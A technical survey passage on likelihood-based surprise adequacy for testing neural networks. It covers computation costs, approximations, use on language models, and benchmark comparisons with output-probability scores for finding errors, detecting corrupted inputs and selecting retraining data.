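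Choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation takes time quadratic in the number of traces, n, because it compares every trace with every other. With 5,000 traces, the 12.5 million pairs take about 1.6 billion multiplications, or 20 times as many as the covariance matrix. Scott's rule avoids these comparisons. Factorisation takes time cubic in the number of neurons, d, but it never dominates the fitting, because *gaussian_kde* requires at least as many traces as neurons, which makes d³ no larger than the nd² multiplications for the covariance matrix.

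Kim and colleagues instead expect matrix inversion to take the most computation for the Mahalanobis distance, which needs the same covariance matrix. With a fast algorithm, inversion time grows as d^2.373, where d is the number of neurons in the layer, and they assume that d^0.373 is typically larger than n, the number of traces. With 5,000 traces, this assumption holds only if the layer has more than about eight billion neurons.

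Fitting the density for a class requires computing its covariance matrix, which takes about nd² multiplications for n training images and d neurons. Scoring m test images of that class takes about mnd. Fitting therefore takes longer than scoring when the class has fewer test images than the layer has neurons.

### Published timings

The three published sets of timings cover different parts of the computation. Weiss and colleagues scored the 10,000 MNIST test images in 4.24 seconds on a 2019 MacBook Pro with a 2.6 GHz i7 processor. That time excludes fitting the KDE and collecting the training traces. The original code took about 10 seconds on the same laptop. On a desktop with an AMD Threadripper processor, both versions took 12 seconds. Weiss and colleagues ran each measurement only once.

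Kim and colleagues used a desktop with an i7-8700 processor and a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The table gives their times in seconds, with the rank correlation between the sampled and the full scores in brackets.

| Network | LSA, all traces | LSA, 10% sample | LSA, 30% sample | Mahalanobis distance, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84 | 12 (0.94) | 30 (0.98) | 7.8 |
| SVHN | 325 | 50 (0.98) | 100 (0.99) | 15.6 |
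| CIFAR-10 | 89 | 17 (0.95) | 36 (0.98) | 25.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27 | 14 (undefined) | 17 (0.95) | 20.3 |
| Dave-2 | 68 | 8.6 (0.92) | 19 (0.97) | 0.08 |
| Chauffeur | 92 | 34 (0.97) | 48 (0.99) | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | 16,276 | failed | 5,024 (0.92) | 15,304 |

The Mahalanobis distance, in the last column, needs the same traces and covariance matrix as LSA but no kernel sum. On MNIST these shared steps took at most 7.8 seconds, so the kernel sum took most of LSA's 84 seconds. That is still far longer than the 4.24 seconds on the laptop. Scoring images one at a time, which repeats the matrix work for each image, might explain part of the difference.

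For Dave-2, the Mahalanobis time of 0.08 seconds is too short to include running the network on 101,396 training images. The 68 seconds for LSA are therefore almost all spent computing the kernel sum, at about 12 milliseconds for each of the 5,614 test images. That would be fast enough to score camera images at 24 frames a second, even though each image is compared with all the training traces.

ImageNet shows the opposite pattern. LSA took about four and a half hours, only 6% longer than the Mahalanobis distance. Kim and colleagues found that running the network on the training images took about 11,000 seconds for either score, or 67% of the total time for LSA and 72% for the Mahalanobis distance. The kernel sum added little time because each of the 50,000 test images was compared only with the roughly 1,281 traces of its own class. That makes 64 million comparisons, not many more than the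 50 million on MNIST, but the network was much larger and had to run on 26 times as many training images.

Weiss and Tonella report that ranking an MNIST test set with per-class LSA took 152 seconds on unspecified hardware, averaged over ten trained networks and over a normal and a corrupted test set. Their traces had 1,600 values, which helps explain why this took so much longer than on the laptop. DeepGini, a score computed from the network's output probabilities, took about 1 second, nearly all of it spent running the network.

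The difference between 1 second and 152 seconds rarely matters if people then label the images. If computer time cost $1 an hour, 152 seconds would cost about 4 cents and the ImageNet run less than $5. Five dollars would pay for about five labels at the $0.87 per segment used earlier for the Hyundai images.

Speed matters more when a program computes the score many times. Weiss and colleagues mention programs that search for new test inputs and use the score to judge each candidate. At the laptop's speed, scoring a million candidates would take about seven minutes.

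### Sampling the training data

The simplest way to save time is to use fewer training traces. On the laptop, a 10% sample reduced the time for LSA from 4.24 to 0.84 seconds. The speedup is fivefold instead of tenfold because some of the work doesn't depend on the number of traces. If the rest is proportional to that number, the fixed work takes about half a second and is probably running the network on the test images.

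Sampling is also the only common shortcut that reduces the number of training images the network must process. On ImageNet, where processing those images took the most time, a 30% sample made LSA 3.2 times as fast, close to the ideal 3.3.

Smaller samples make the ranking less stable. Kim and colleagues report high rank correlations, but these cover the whole test set, while a tester usually labels only the top of the list. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.94 would mean that about a third of the 100 highest-scoring images out of 10,000 drop out of the top 100. Fewer would drop out if the strangest images scored far above the rest. Very small samples can also make the covariance matrix impossible to invert, as happened on CIFAR-100.

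Weiss and colleagues measured how sampling the training images affects detection, averaging over 100 trained networks. With half of the images, LSA separated attacked and corrupted digits from normal ones almost as well as it did with all of them. Sampling weakened LSA's detection slightly more than that of the distance-based score, especially on attacked images.

They drew the samples for LSA at random and rejected two alternatives. One was to keep only the least surprising training images, which removes outliers. They considered this unnecessary for LSA because outliers have a low density anyway. In a wide layer, however, a single outlier can largely determine the score of a nearby input. The ordinary seven in the earlier example got almost all of its density from one training trace at a distance of 12. If the training set contained one traffic sign that the network classifies as a seven,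 a new sign at a distance of 12 from it would also score about −95, however far both signs were from any real seven.

The other alternative drops one of any two training traces that nearly coincide. Weiss and colleagues rejected it because it thins out the densest regions, which a density estimate is supposed to find. But dropping one of two identical traces at most halves the sum of the kernels, which raises the score by no more than 0.7 nats. A tester can avoid even this by giving the remaining trace a weight of 2 in *gaussian_kde*, which produces the same estimate as keeping both, apart from a slight change in Scott's factor. Finding the near-duplicates takes a quadratic number of comparisons in the worst case, but it only has to be done once.

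### Comparing each input with fewer traces

If the tester wants per-class LSA, fitting each class separately reduces the number of comparisons without any approximation. With ten equal classes, each input needs a tenth of the comparisons. In their 2026 experiments on ordering test inputs, Li and colleagues report a result for per-class LSA on DBPedia, which has 560,000 training texts in 14 classes, but none for a single KDE fitted to all the texts. The amount of computation is a likely reason. If the traces have 768 values, the usual width for their language model, BERT, scoring the 70,000 test texts takes about 30 trillion multiplications with one KDE and 2 trillion with 14.

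Each class needs its own covariance matrix. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, each matrix takes 67 megabytes in single precision, so 1,000 classes would need 67 gigabytes.

Within a class, a tree can sometimes avoid most of the comparisons. It divides the traces into nested groups and stores the centre and radius of each. The program measures the distance from a new trace to a group's centre, then uses the radius to work out the smallest and largest possible distances to any trace in the group. If the kernel has nearly the same height at both distances, the program adds the whole group's contribution at once. If even the closest possible trace would contribute almost nothing, it skips the group.

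This works well with two or three neurons but hardly at all with 128. In whitened coordinates, typical training traces are about 11.3 from the mean, and so is a typical new trace. These distances show only that each training trace is between 0 and 22.6 from the new one. Splitting the group in half along one direction leaves the spread in the other 127 unchanged, so the bounds at the next level of the tree are little tighter.

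A program can approximate the sum of kernels with a polynomial, so that the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of traces. But a degree-four polynomial in 128 variables has about 12 million coefficients, far more than the 640,000 values in a class's traces.

An approximation based on nearest neighbours suits wide layers better, because a few close traces supply most of the density there. Suppose the program finds the k nearest traces and ignores the rest. None of the ignored traces can contribute more than the k-th nearest, so the score is too high by at most

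log(1 + (n − k) × exp(−(r_k² − r₁²)/(2h²)))

where r₁ and r_k are the whitened distances to the nearest and the k-th nearest trace. The bound is useful if r_k is clearly larger than r₁.

The program still has to find the neighbours, which it can do by hashing. Each trace gets a short code, for example one recording which side of several random planes it lies on. Nearby traces tend to share a code, so the program compares a new trace only with those whose codes match, but it can miss the nearest one. In the idealised 128-neuron layer, the second-nearest trace is typically only 0.15 farther away. If the nearest supplied all the density, using the second instead would raise the score by about 2 nats, while the scores of ordinary inputs already differ by about 8 nats. The error could be much larger for a strange input with only one training trace near it.

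Li and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method estimates density using only the distance r to the k-th nearest trace. The negative logarithm of this density is d × log r plus a constant. They set k to a fixed proportion of each class and scale every trace to length one instead of whitening it. The method avoids computing exponentials and a covariance matrix, but it ignores how the neurons vary together.

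A graphics card makes the same comparisons faster by doing many at once. Anomalib's code can run on one, but it returns the density instead of its logarithm. In single precision, an exponential smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵ rounds to zero. With 128 neurons and Scott's rule, the density is then zero for every input whose nearest trace is more than about 13.5 away, compared with about 36 in double precision. Since 13 is a typical distance, many ordinary inputs would get the same score as the strangest ones. To prevent this, a tester would have to change the code to work with logarithms.

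### A few Gaussians instead of thousands of kernels

A Gaussian mixture replaces the kernels with a few larger bell curves, each with its own centre, covariance matrix and weight. According to Weiss and Tonella, Kim and Yoo proposed this version of LSA in 2021 for activations that form several clusters. The score is still the negative logarithm of the density.

A mixture with three components needs about 49,000 multiplications to score an input on a layer of 128 neurons, compared with 640,000 for a KDE on 5,000 traces. The tester also no longer needs to keep the training traces, which is useful if the data are confidential or the score has to run on a small device. The mixture's relative advantage shrinks as the layer gets wider, because its multiplications grow with the square of the number of neurons, while the KDE's grow only linearly. With 1,600 neurons and 6,000 traces per class, the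 mixture needs 7.7 million multiplications and the KDE 9.6 million.

Fitting the mixture takes longer than fitting a KDE. The usual procedure alternates between working out how much of each trace belongs to each component and recalculating the components from these shares. Each round takes about as long as computing one covariance matrix per component from all the traces. Each component needs enough traces to estimate its covariance matrix, and the tester has to choose the number of components.

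In Weiss and Tonella's MNIST timings, LSA took 152 seconds, the per-class mixture took 107, and the Mahalanobis distance took 60. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a mixture with a single component. Kim and colleagues recommend it for general use because it takes the least computation of the scores they compared.

### Large language models

A typical language model with seven billion parameters has a width of 4,096. One million traces of that width take about 16 gigabytes in single precision. SciPy calculates in double precision, which needs twice as much. After whitening, scoring one input against these traces takes about four billion multiplications.

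The model performs roughly seven billion multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads, so for an input of 500 tokens, the score adds only about 0.1% to the computation. Collecting the traces takes far more computation. Running the model on a million such inputs takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, or ten hours on hardware that performs 10¹⁴ a second. Scoring inputs in batches still saves time, because otherwise the computer has to read all 16 gigabytes from memory for every input.

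A language model produces a vector for every token, so the tester also has to decide what counts as one trace. Keeping every vector would multiply the storage by 500, to about 8 terabytes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) averages the hidden states over each answer's tokens to get one trace per answer. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores every token separately and averages the scores. Scoring tokens separately can detect a few very unusual tokens that averaging the hidden states would hide.

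Most of this work uses scores that take less computation than a KDE. Both studies use versions of the Mahalanobis distance. One version in the 2026 study first projects the hidden states to fewer dimensions and reduces the influence of outliers on the covariance matrix. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) includes a KDE among several density scores on a text model's hidden representations. These scores need only one run of the model per input, unlike methods that run it repeatedly with random neurons switched off.

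In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) apply LSA itself and six other scores to 17 language models that classify program code, the largest with seven billion parameters. The tasks are finding duplicated code, security vulnerabilities and technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). They leave out models that generate code because the scores assume a single predicted label instead of a sequence of tokens.

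For such models, a shortage of training data is a bigger obstacle than computing time. With 4,096 neurons, the covariance matrix needs at least 4,097 training examples per class, and a specialised dataset may have fewer.

### When the training data aren't available

Asgari and colleagues could compute LSA because they chose public models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) for each task. They required the fine-tuning data to be clearly separate from the test data. The activation traces come from the fine-tuning data, so the score measures how unusual an input is for the task, not how unusual it is relative to all the model's earlier training data.

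*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods* notes that the datasets used in pre-training, the first stage of training, are extremely large and usually not public. Even a tester with access couldn't use all the data, because at a width of 4,096, the traces of two trillion tokens would take about 33 petabytes of storage. A random sample might be enough, but drawing one also requires access.

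Its solution is to build the reference set from the model's own high-quality answers. A high score now means that an answer is unlike the model's good answers, which may be closer to what a tester wants to know. But a person or another model must first judge which answers are good, and the reason for using a novelty score was to avoid that kind of work.

A tester can also use a collection of ordinary inputs for the task. If the collection is 5,000 English customer emails, an email in French would probably score very high, even if the model was pre-trained on a lot of French and handles it well. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* includes a score that subtracts a second Mahalanobis distance, fitted to a broad general-purpose collection of text. Subtracting it lowers the score of inputs that are rare in any text, so the result better reflects how unusual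 an input is for the task. The score doesn't show whether the model was trained on similar inputs.

Many commercial language models don't give outsiders access to their hidden layers, which rules out LSA. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids hidden layers for this reason, and because using them can take a lot of computation even in open models. A tester could run the inputs through a different, open model and score its activations, but would then learn which inputs are unusual for that model rather than the one being tested. Liu and colleagues rank test inputs without reading the training data, by checking whether copies of the network saved during training agree in their predictions, but an outside tester is unlikely to have those copies either.

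## How well the score finds misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs

A tester might use LSA to find inputs that the network misclassifies or that are unlike the training data, or to choose examples for retraining. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a blurred seven is out-of-distribution even if the network classifies it correctly. When the network misclassifies a sharp, ordinary seven as a one, the image's trace may still be typical of the digit one. Adding either image to the training set may not improve the network's accuracy.

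### Accuracy falls as the score rises

In 2018, Kim and colleagues sorted the ordinary test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by LSA and measured accuracy on progressively larger sets. They built one series of sets starting with the least surprising images, another starting with the most surprising, and a third by adding images at random. Accuracy was highest on the least surprising images and fell as they added more surprising ones. In 2023, Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

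A weak score can also produce this pattern. Suppose LSA ranks a random misclassified image above a random correctly classified one only 60% of the time, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy would then drop from 82% on all test images to about 72% on the most surprising tenth. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare LSA with the network's own confidence, which a tester gets with every prediction without extra computation.

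*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* compared LSA with scores based on the network's uncertainty. It used two networks that were each about 92% to 93% accurate, one on CIFAR-10 and one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. For each score, it measured accuracy starting with the images ranked most likely to be misclassified, then added the rest in ten steps. Accuracy rose at every step with the uncertainty scores. With LSA, it rose overall but fell at some steps.

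The study also reports Kendall's rank correlation between each score and whether the prediction was correct. The correlation was −0.08 on CIFAR-10 and −0.07 on Fashion-MNIST for LSA, and 0.32 and 0.31 for the network's highest output probability. The signs differ because LSA should be higher for wrong predictions, while the output probability should be higher for correct ones. The negative sign for LSA also suggests that the study's code doesn't follow its printed formula, because that formula would rank inputs in the opposite order.

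These correlations are small partly because Kendall's coefficient can't reach 1 when one of the variables is only "right" or "wrong". With an error rate p and no tied scores, the maximum of its usual version is √(2p(1−p)), or about 0.38 for the CIFAR-10 network. Once divided by this maximum, the correlations can be converted to ROC-AUC. LSA then gets about 60% on both datasets, so it carries some information about errors, but far less than the output probability, which gets about 92% or 93%.

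### Comparison with the output probability

In the most thorough comparison, Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks for each of four tasks: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB, where a transformer classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each network ends in a softmax, which turns its outputs into class probabilities that sum to one. The simplest confidence score is one minus the highest of these probabilities.

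They graded each ranking by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which counts every misclassified input as a fault and rewards rankings that place faults early. For n inputs with m faults,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the faults' positions)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

Suppose two of ten inputs are misclassified and the ranking puts them first and fourth. The APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20, or 80%. Random order gives about 50%. Even a perfect ranking stays below 100%, because the misclassified inputs themselves take up places in the list. Here, putting them first and second gives 90%.

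The table gives the results on ordinary test data. The last row is the APFD of a perfect ranking, calculated from the networks' average accuracy.

| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-class LSA | 87.47% | 60.99% | 49.77% | 55.83% |
| Per-class Gaussian mixture | 89.59% | 64.06% | 52.69% | 55.95% |
| Per-class Mahalanobis distance | 89.86% | 64.34% | 56.13% | 65.78% |
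| Mahalanobis distance, several clusters per class | 79.94% | 56.23% | 51.39% | 60.43% |
| Distance-based score | 92.48% | 76.71% | 61.17% | 66.20% |
| One minus the top probability | 98.22% | 86.42% | 70.81% | 73.52% |
| Perfect ranking | 99.6% | 95.1% | 84.6% | 91.9% |

LSA helps find misclassified images on MNIST, but the network's output probability works much better. When 10,000 images are ranked by LSA, the average misclassified image is at about position 1,250, compared with about position 180 when they are ranked by output probability. On CIFAR-10, ranking by LSA is no better than random order.

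More elaborate scores based on the output probabilities, such as DeepGini, came within half a point of the simple one. On IMDB they all scored 73.52%, because with only two classes the top probability determines the other one, so all these scores rank the reviews identically. Weiss and Tonella's statistical tests over the 100 networks confirmed that the softmax-based scores beat the surprise scores, with a large effect, and found no significant difference among the softmax-based scores.

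APFD depends on the error rate, so converting it to ROC-AUC makes studies easier to compare. After conversion, LSA gets a ROC-AUC of about 88% on MNIST, 62% on Fashion-MNIST, 50% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on IMDB. The output probability gets about 99%, 90%, 80% and 78% on the same datasets. The Fashion-MNIST figures are close to the 59% and 92% implied by the correlations in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, even though a different group obtained those with a different network.

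The gap between surprise and output probability in finding errors can be smaller on shifted data. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trained four networks on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, a related set of handwritten characters. They measured the area under the curve of errors found as a percentage of the area for a perfect ranking, so their results aren't comparable with those in the table. The distance-based score reached 88.1% to 94.3%, and a softmax-based score reached 87.9% to 94.8%. They didn't test LSA because they considered it slower and harder to tune.

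### Why finding unusual inputs isn't enough

Weiss and Tonella also added an equal number of corrupted inputs to each test set. The corrupted pictures had changes such as noise, blur or rotation, and the corrupted reviews had typing errors and wrong autocompletions. These additions should favour a novelty score, because they are both stranger and harder to classify.

The next table includes an estimate for a hypothetical detector that ranks every corrupted input ahead of every ordinary one but orders the inputs within each group at random.

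| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-class LSA | 65.13% | 64.26% | 47.28% | 56.14% |
| One minus the top probability | 88.09% | 72.26% | 68.79% | 68.93% |
| Perfect detector of corruption (estimate) | 72% | 66% | 53% | 54% |

On all four tasks, even the perfect detector ranks errors worse than the output probability does. The networks' accuracy on the mixed MNIST set implies that they still classify about 88% of the corrupted digits correctly, so a tester who labelled all the corrupted digits first would mostly be labelling inputs the networks got right. A better density estimate wouldn't fix this, because the limit comes from using novelty to find errors.

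Weiss and Tonella chose corruptions over adversarial examples to keep the comparison fair. Many attacks stop as soon as a wrong class has the highest probability, which leaves the right class close behind, and any score based on the output probabilities can easily detect this. DeepGini's APFD on MNIST was over 98% in an earlier study with adversarial examples, but 87.80% with corruptions. Other attacks can produce confident errors that output probabilities don't reveal. Byun and colleagues give the example of an altered picture of an ostrich that a network classifies as a panda with 99% confidence.

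### Detecting attacked and corrupted images

LSA does better at detecting altered images, whether or not the network misclassifies them. Weiss and colleagues used their 100 retrained MNIST networks to measure how well LSA separated ordinary test images from FGSM images and from corrupted ones.

| Altered images | Score | Mean ROC-AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | LSA | 92.4% | 1.4 points |
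| FGSM | Distance-based score | 97.1% | 0.8 points |
| Corrupted | LSA | 77.9% | 0.8 points |
| Corrupted | Distance-based score | 83.5% | 0.3 points |

Suppose the LSA scores of ordinary and altered images follow bell curves of equal width, and the tester sets a threshold that flags 5% of the ordinary images. At these averages, LSA would flag about 65% of the FGSM images but only 29% of the corrupted ones. The corrupted images better represent everyday use, because real cameras and scanners produce blur and poor contrast but not FGSM noise. An attacker who knows a density detector is in use can also evade it.

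Across 100 networks that differ only in random influences on training, such as their starting weights, LSA's ROC-AUC ranged from 75.8% to 79.5% on corrupted images and from 88.2% to 96.3% on FGSM. A typical pair of networks would differ by about 1.6 points on FGSM.

Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several trained networks and averaging the results. This gives a better estimate of how well the method works in general, but a tester can't determine from the average whether LSA works better or worse than usual on the one network going into use.

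The experiment doesn't compare LSA with the network's output probability, so it doesn't show which detects altered images better. It also covers only MNIST.

### Choosing images for retraining

In the retraining experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues drew each sample of 100 adversarial images from the lowest quarter, the lowest half, the lowest three quarters or all of the LSA range. They trained the network for five more rounds on each sample and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images. The table gives their 2018 results for the narrowest and widest ranges, as means and standard deviations over 20 runs.

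| Network and attack | Before retraining | Lowest quarter | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 11.65% | 25.81 ± 1.95% | 23.70 ± 4.98% |
| MNIST, BIM-A | 9.38% | 95.14 ± 0.69% | 95.90 ± 0.79% |
| MNIST, BIM-B | 9.38% | 41.00 ± 0.01% | 40.93 ± 0.18% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 18.88% | 72.67 ± 3.09% | 77.37 ± 1.75% |
| MNIST, C&W | 8.92% | 92.51 ± 0.51% | 92.56 ± 0.77% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 6.13% | 11.07 ± 1.20% | 12.53 ± 1.19% |
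| CIFAR-10, BIM-A | 0.00% | 32.34 ± 1.70% | 32.79 ± 2.29% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-B | 0.00% | 0.59 ± 1.76% | 0.60 ± 1.76% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 2.68% | 32.80 ± 2.05% | 35.83 ± 2.54% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.31% | 34.38 ± 2.83% | 45.74 ± 2.04% |

Retraining on adversarial images from either range produced most of the improvement. The full range was better by three points or more for JSMA on both datasets and for C&W on CIFAR-10. In the other seven cases, the two ranges were within about two points of each other.

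The 2018 paper's headline 77.5% relative increase in accuracy comes from the distance-based score, not LSA. On MNIST with FGSM, accuracy rose from 15.60% for the lowest quarter to 27.69% for the full range. LSA's largest relative increase was 33%, for C&W on CIFAR-10.

The design also makes it hard to credit LSA for the gains. Drawing from the full range is nearly the same as drawing at random, because it leaves out only images with scores outside the limits. The experiment therefore shows that avoiding surprising images can hurt, but it doesn't test whether choosing the most surprising ones helps.

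Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with newly trained networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on C&W images rose again, from 36.23% to 45.69%. On MNIST, accuracy on C&W images after retraining was only 12% to 15%, compared with over 92% in 2018. Whatever changed between the two experiments affected this accuracy far more than the range of LSA did. On CIFAR-100, retraining lowered accuracy on BIM-A images from 44.36% to about 40%, whichever range they used. They concluded that surprise alone probably isn't enough to guide retraining, because an image can be unfamiliar without being what the network needs to learn.

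Weiss and Tonella did compare the scores with random selection. They took part of each test set as a pool, chose images from it by each method, retrained the network with them, and measured accuracy on the rest of the test set. This is a form of active learning, in which a model's own scores determine which examples people label next. The last two columns give the difference in accuracy from random selection, in percentage points.

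| Test data | Before | Random selection | LSA | One minus the top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.15% | 99.15% | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| MNIST, half corrupted | 93.68% | 95.52% | +0.11 | +0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 90.15% | 90.12% | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST, half corrupted | 72.17% | 75.20% | +0.78 | +1.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 69.16% | 69.42% | −0.10 | +0.04 |
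| CIFAR-10, half corrupted | 64.74% | 65.66% | +0.23 | +0.42 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 83.72% | 83.95% | +0.23 | +0.29 |
| IMDB, half corrupted | 80.28% | 81.45% | +0.20 | +0.38 |

LSA beat random selection in seven of the eight rows, but by less than a point each time. The output probability beat LSA in all eight. Weiss and Tonella found that random influences on training largely determined the final accuracy, so the smallest differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

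*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* found a similar result with larger batches. It started with 10,000 training images and added 5,000 at a time. After three additions, the uncertainty scores raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Fashion-MNIST and 8 points on CIFAR-10. LSA, the distance-based score and random selection each raised it by about 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST and 7 points on CIFAR-10.

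### Could better settings explain the weak results?

LSA might find more ordinary errors at a different layer. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* used the deepest hidden layer and attributes that choice to Kim and colleagues. But for their accuracy plots, Kim and colleagues used the second of three activation layers on MNIST and the sixth of eight on CIFAR-10. Weiss and Tonella's MNIST traces had 1,600 values, far too many for a reliable density estimate from about 6,000 images per class. None of these studies searched for the layer at which LSA finds the most ordinary errors.

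Weiss and Tonella's regularisation of the covariance matrix, or their score of 0 for failed fits, could also have worsened LSA's ranking of inputs. Their results for other scores limit how much of LSA's poor performance these choices can explain. On ordinary data, the Mahalanobis distance, which avoids the kernel estimate, beat LSA by 2 to 10 points of APFD but was still 8 to 22 points behind the output probability. The distance-based score, which needs no covariance matrix, was 6 to 10 points behind the output probability.

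The class constants may partly explain why LSA does worse than the Mahalanobis distance. With 1,600 values per trace, a class whose activations are spread 5% more widely in every direction gets scores about 78 nats higher. The IMDB results fit this explanation. The Gaussian mixture, which has similar constants, had almost the same APFD as LSA, while the Mahalanobis distance, which has none, scored about ten points higher. Ranking inputs by percentile within each class would be an easy way to test this, but even if it removed the whole difference, LSA would only match the Mahalanobis distance.

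### Networks without output probabilities

A stronger argument for LSA is that it works on networks that predict a number, such as a steering angle. These networks have no softmax, so they can't use the softmax-based score that beats LSA on classifiers.

There is little evidence that LSA finds errors in such networks. Kim and colleagues picked altered road images with low, medium and high LSA and judged by eye that the high-scoring ones were harder to recognise. They didn't report whether the steering error was larger on those images. In 2023 they noticed that some high-scoring images for Dave-2 were barely distorted but had a brownish tinge, which was rare in the training set. The network may still steer well on such images despite their unusual colour.

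The retraining results for Dave-2 are also inconclusive, with neither the lowest quarter of the LSA range nor the full range clearly better as a source of training images. In 2018, retraining on images partly blacked out by a single rectangle reduced the mean squared error from 0.421 to 0.059 with the lowest quarter and 0.055 with the full range. For images with changed lighting, the error fell from 0.382 to 0.057 with the lowest quarter and 0.060 with the full range. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which were as high as 0.014.

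Another way to find errors in these networks is to run each input repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measure how much the predictions vary. Byun and colleagues did this with 100 runs per image on two versions of TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line of a taxiway. Ranking the images by this variation reached 86.2% of the area for a perfect ranking on one version and 77.6% on the other, where random order would give a little over 50%. The method needs a network with suitable dropout layers and many more runs than LSA, which needs one per image. They didn't test a surprise score on TaxiNet, so it isn't known which method would find more errors.

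### Newer comparisons

LSA has become a standard baseline and still appears in comparisons from 2026, including Asgari and colleagues' study of language models that classify code. Weiss and colleagues found 15 papers that had used surprise scores in experiments by January 2021, and in those that introduced a rival technique, the rival did better. These results are limited evidence that the rivals are better, because researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to an old one, and they have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Weiss and Tonella's results are stronger evidence because they were replicating other people's work.

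*MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) includes LSA among ten baselines for testing fine-tuned image classifiers. Its method trains a separate model on the outputs of both the fine-tuned network and the original. Where the two networks behave differently, fine-tuning has probably moved a class boundary, so an error is more likely. Across 68 fine-tuned networks, when selecting 1% to 10% of the test set, MetaSel consistently found more misclassified inputs than any of the baselines. It needs the original network, which a tester may not have.

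DATIS, another of the ten baselines, uses almost the same information as LSA but also compares the classes of the nearby training inputs. It finds the nearest training traces, gives each a weight that falls off exponentially with squared distance, and adds up the weights by the inputs' true labels. The score is the largest total for any other class divided by the total for the predicted class. Suppose 60% of the weight around an image belongs to sevens and 30% to ones. If the network predicts a seven, the score is 0.5. If it predicts a one, the score is 2, so the image ranks higher. Per-class LSA ignores the other class, so it can give a low score in both cases if enough traces of the predicted class are nearby. However, DATIS can miss an image that is far from all the training data, because shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.
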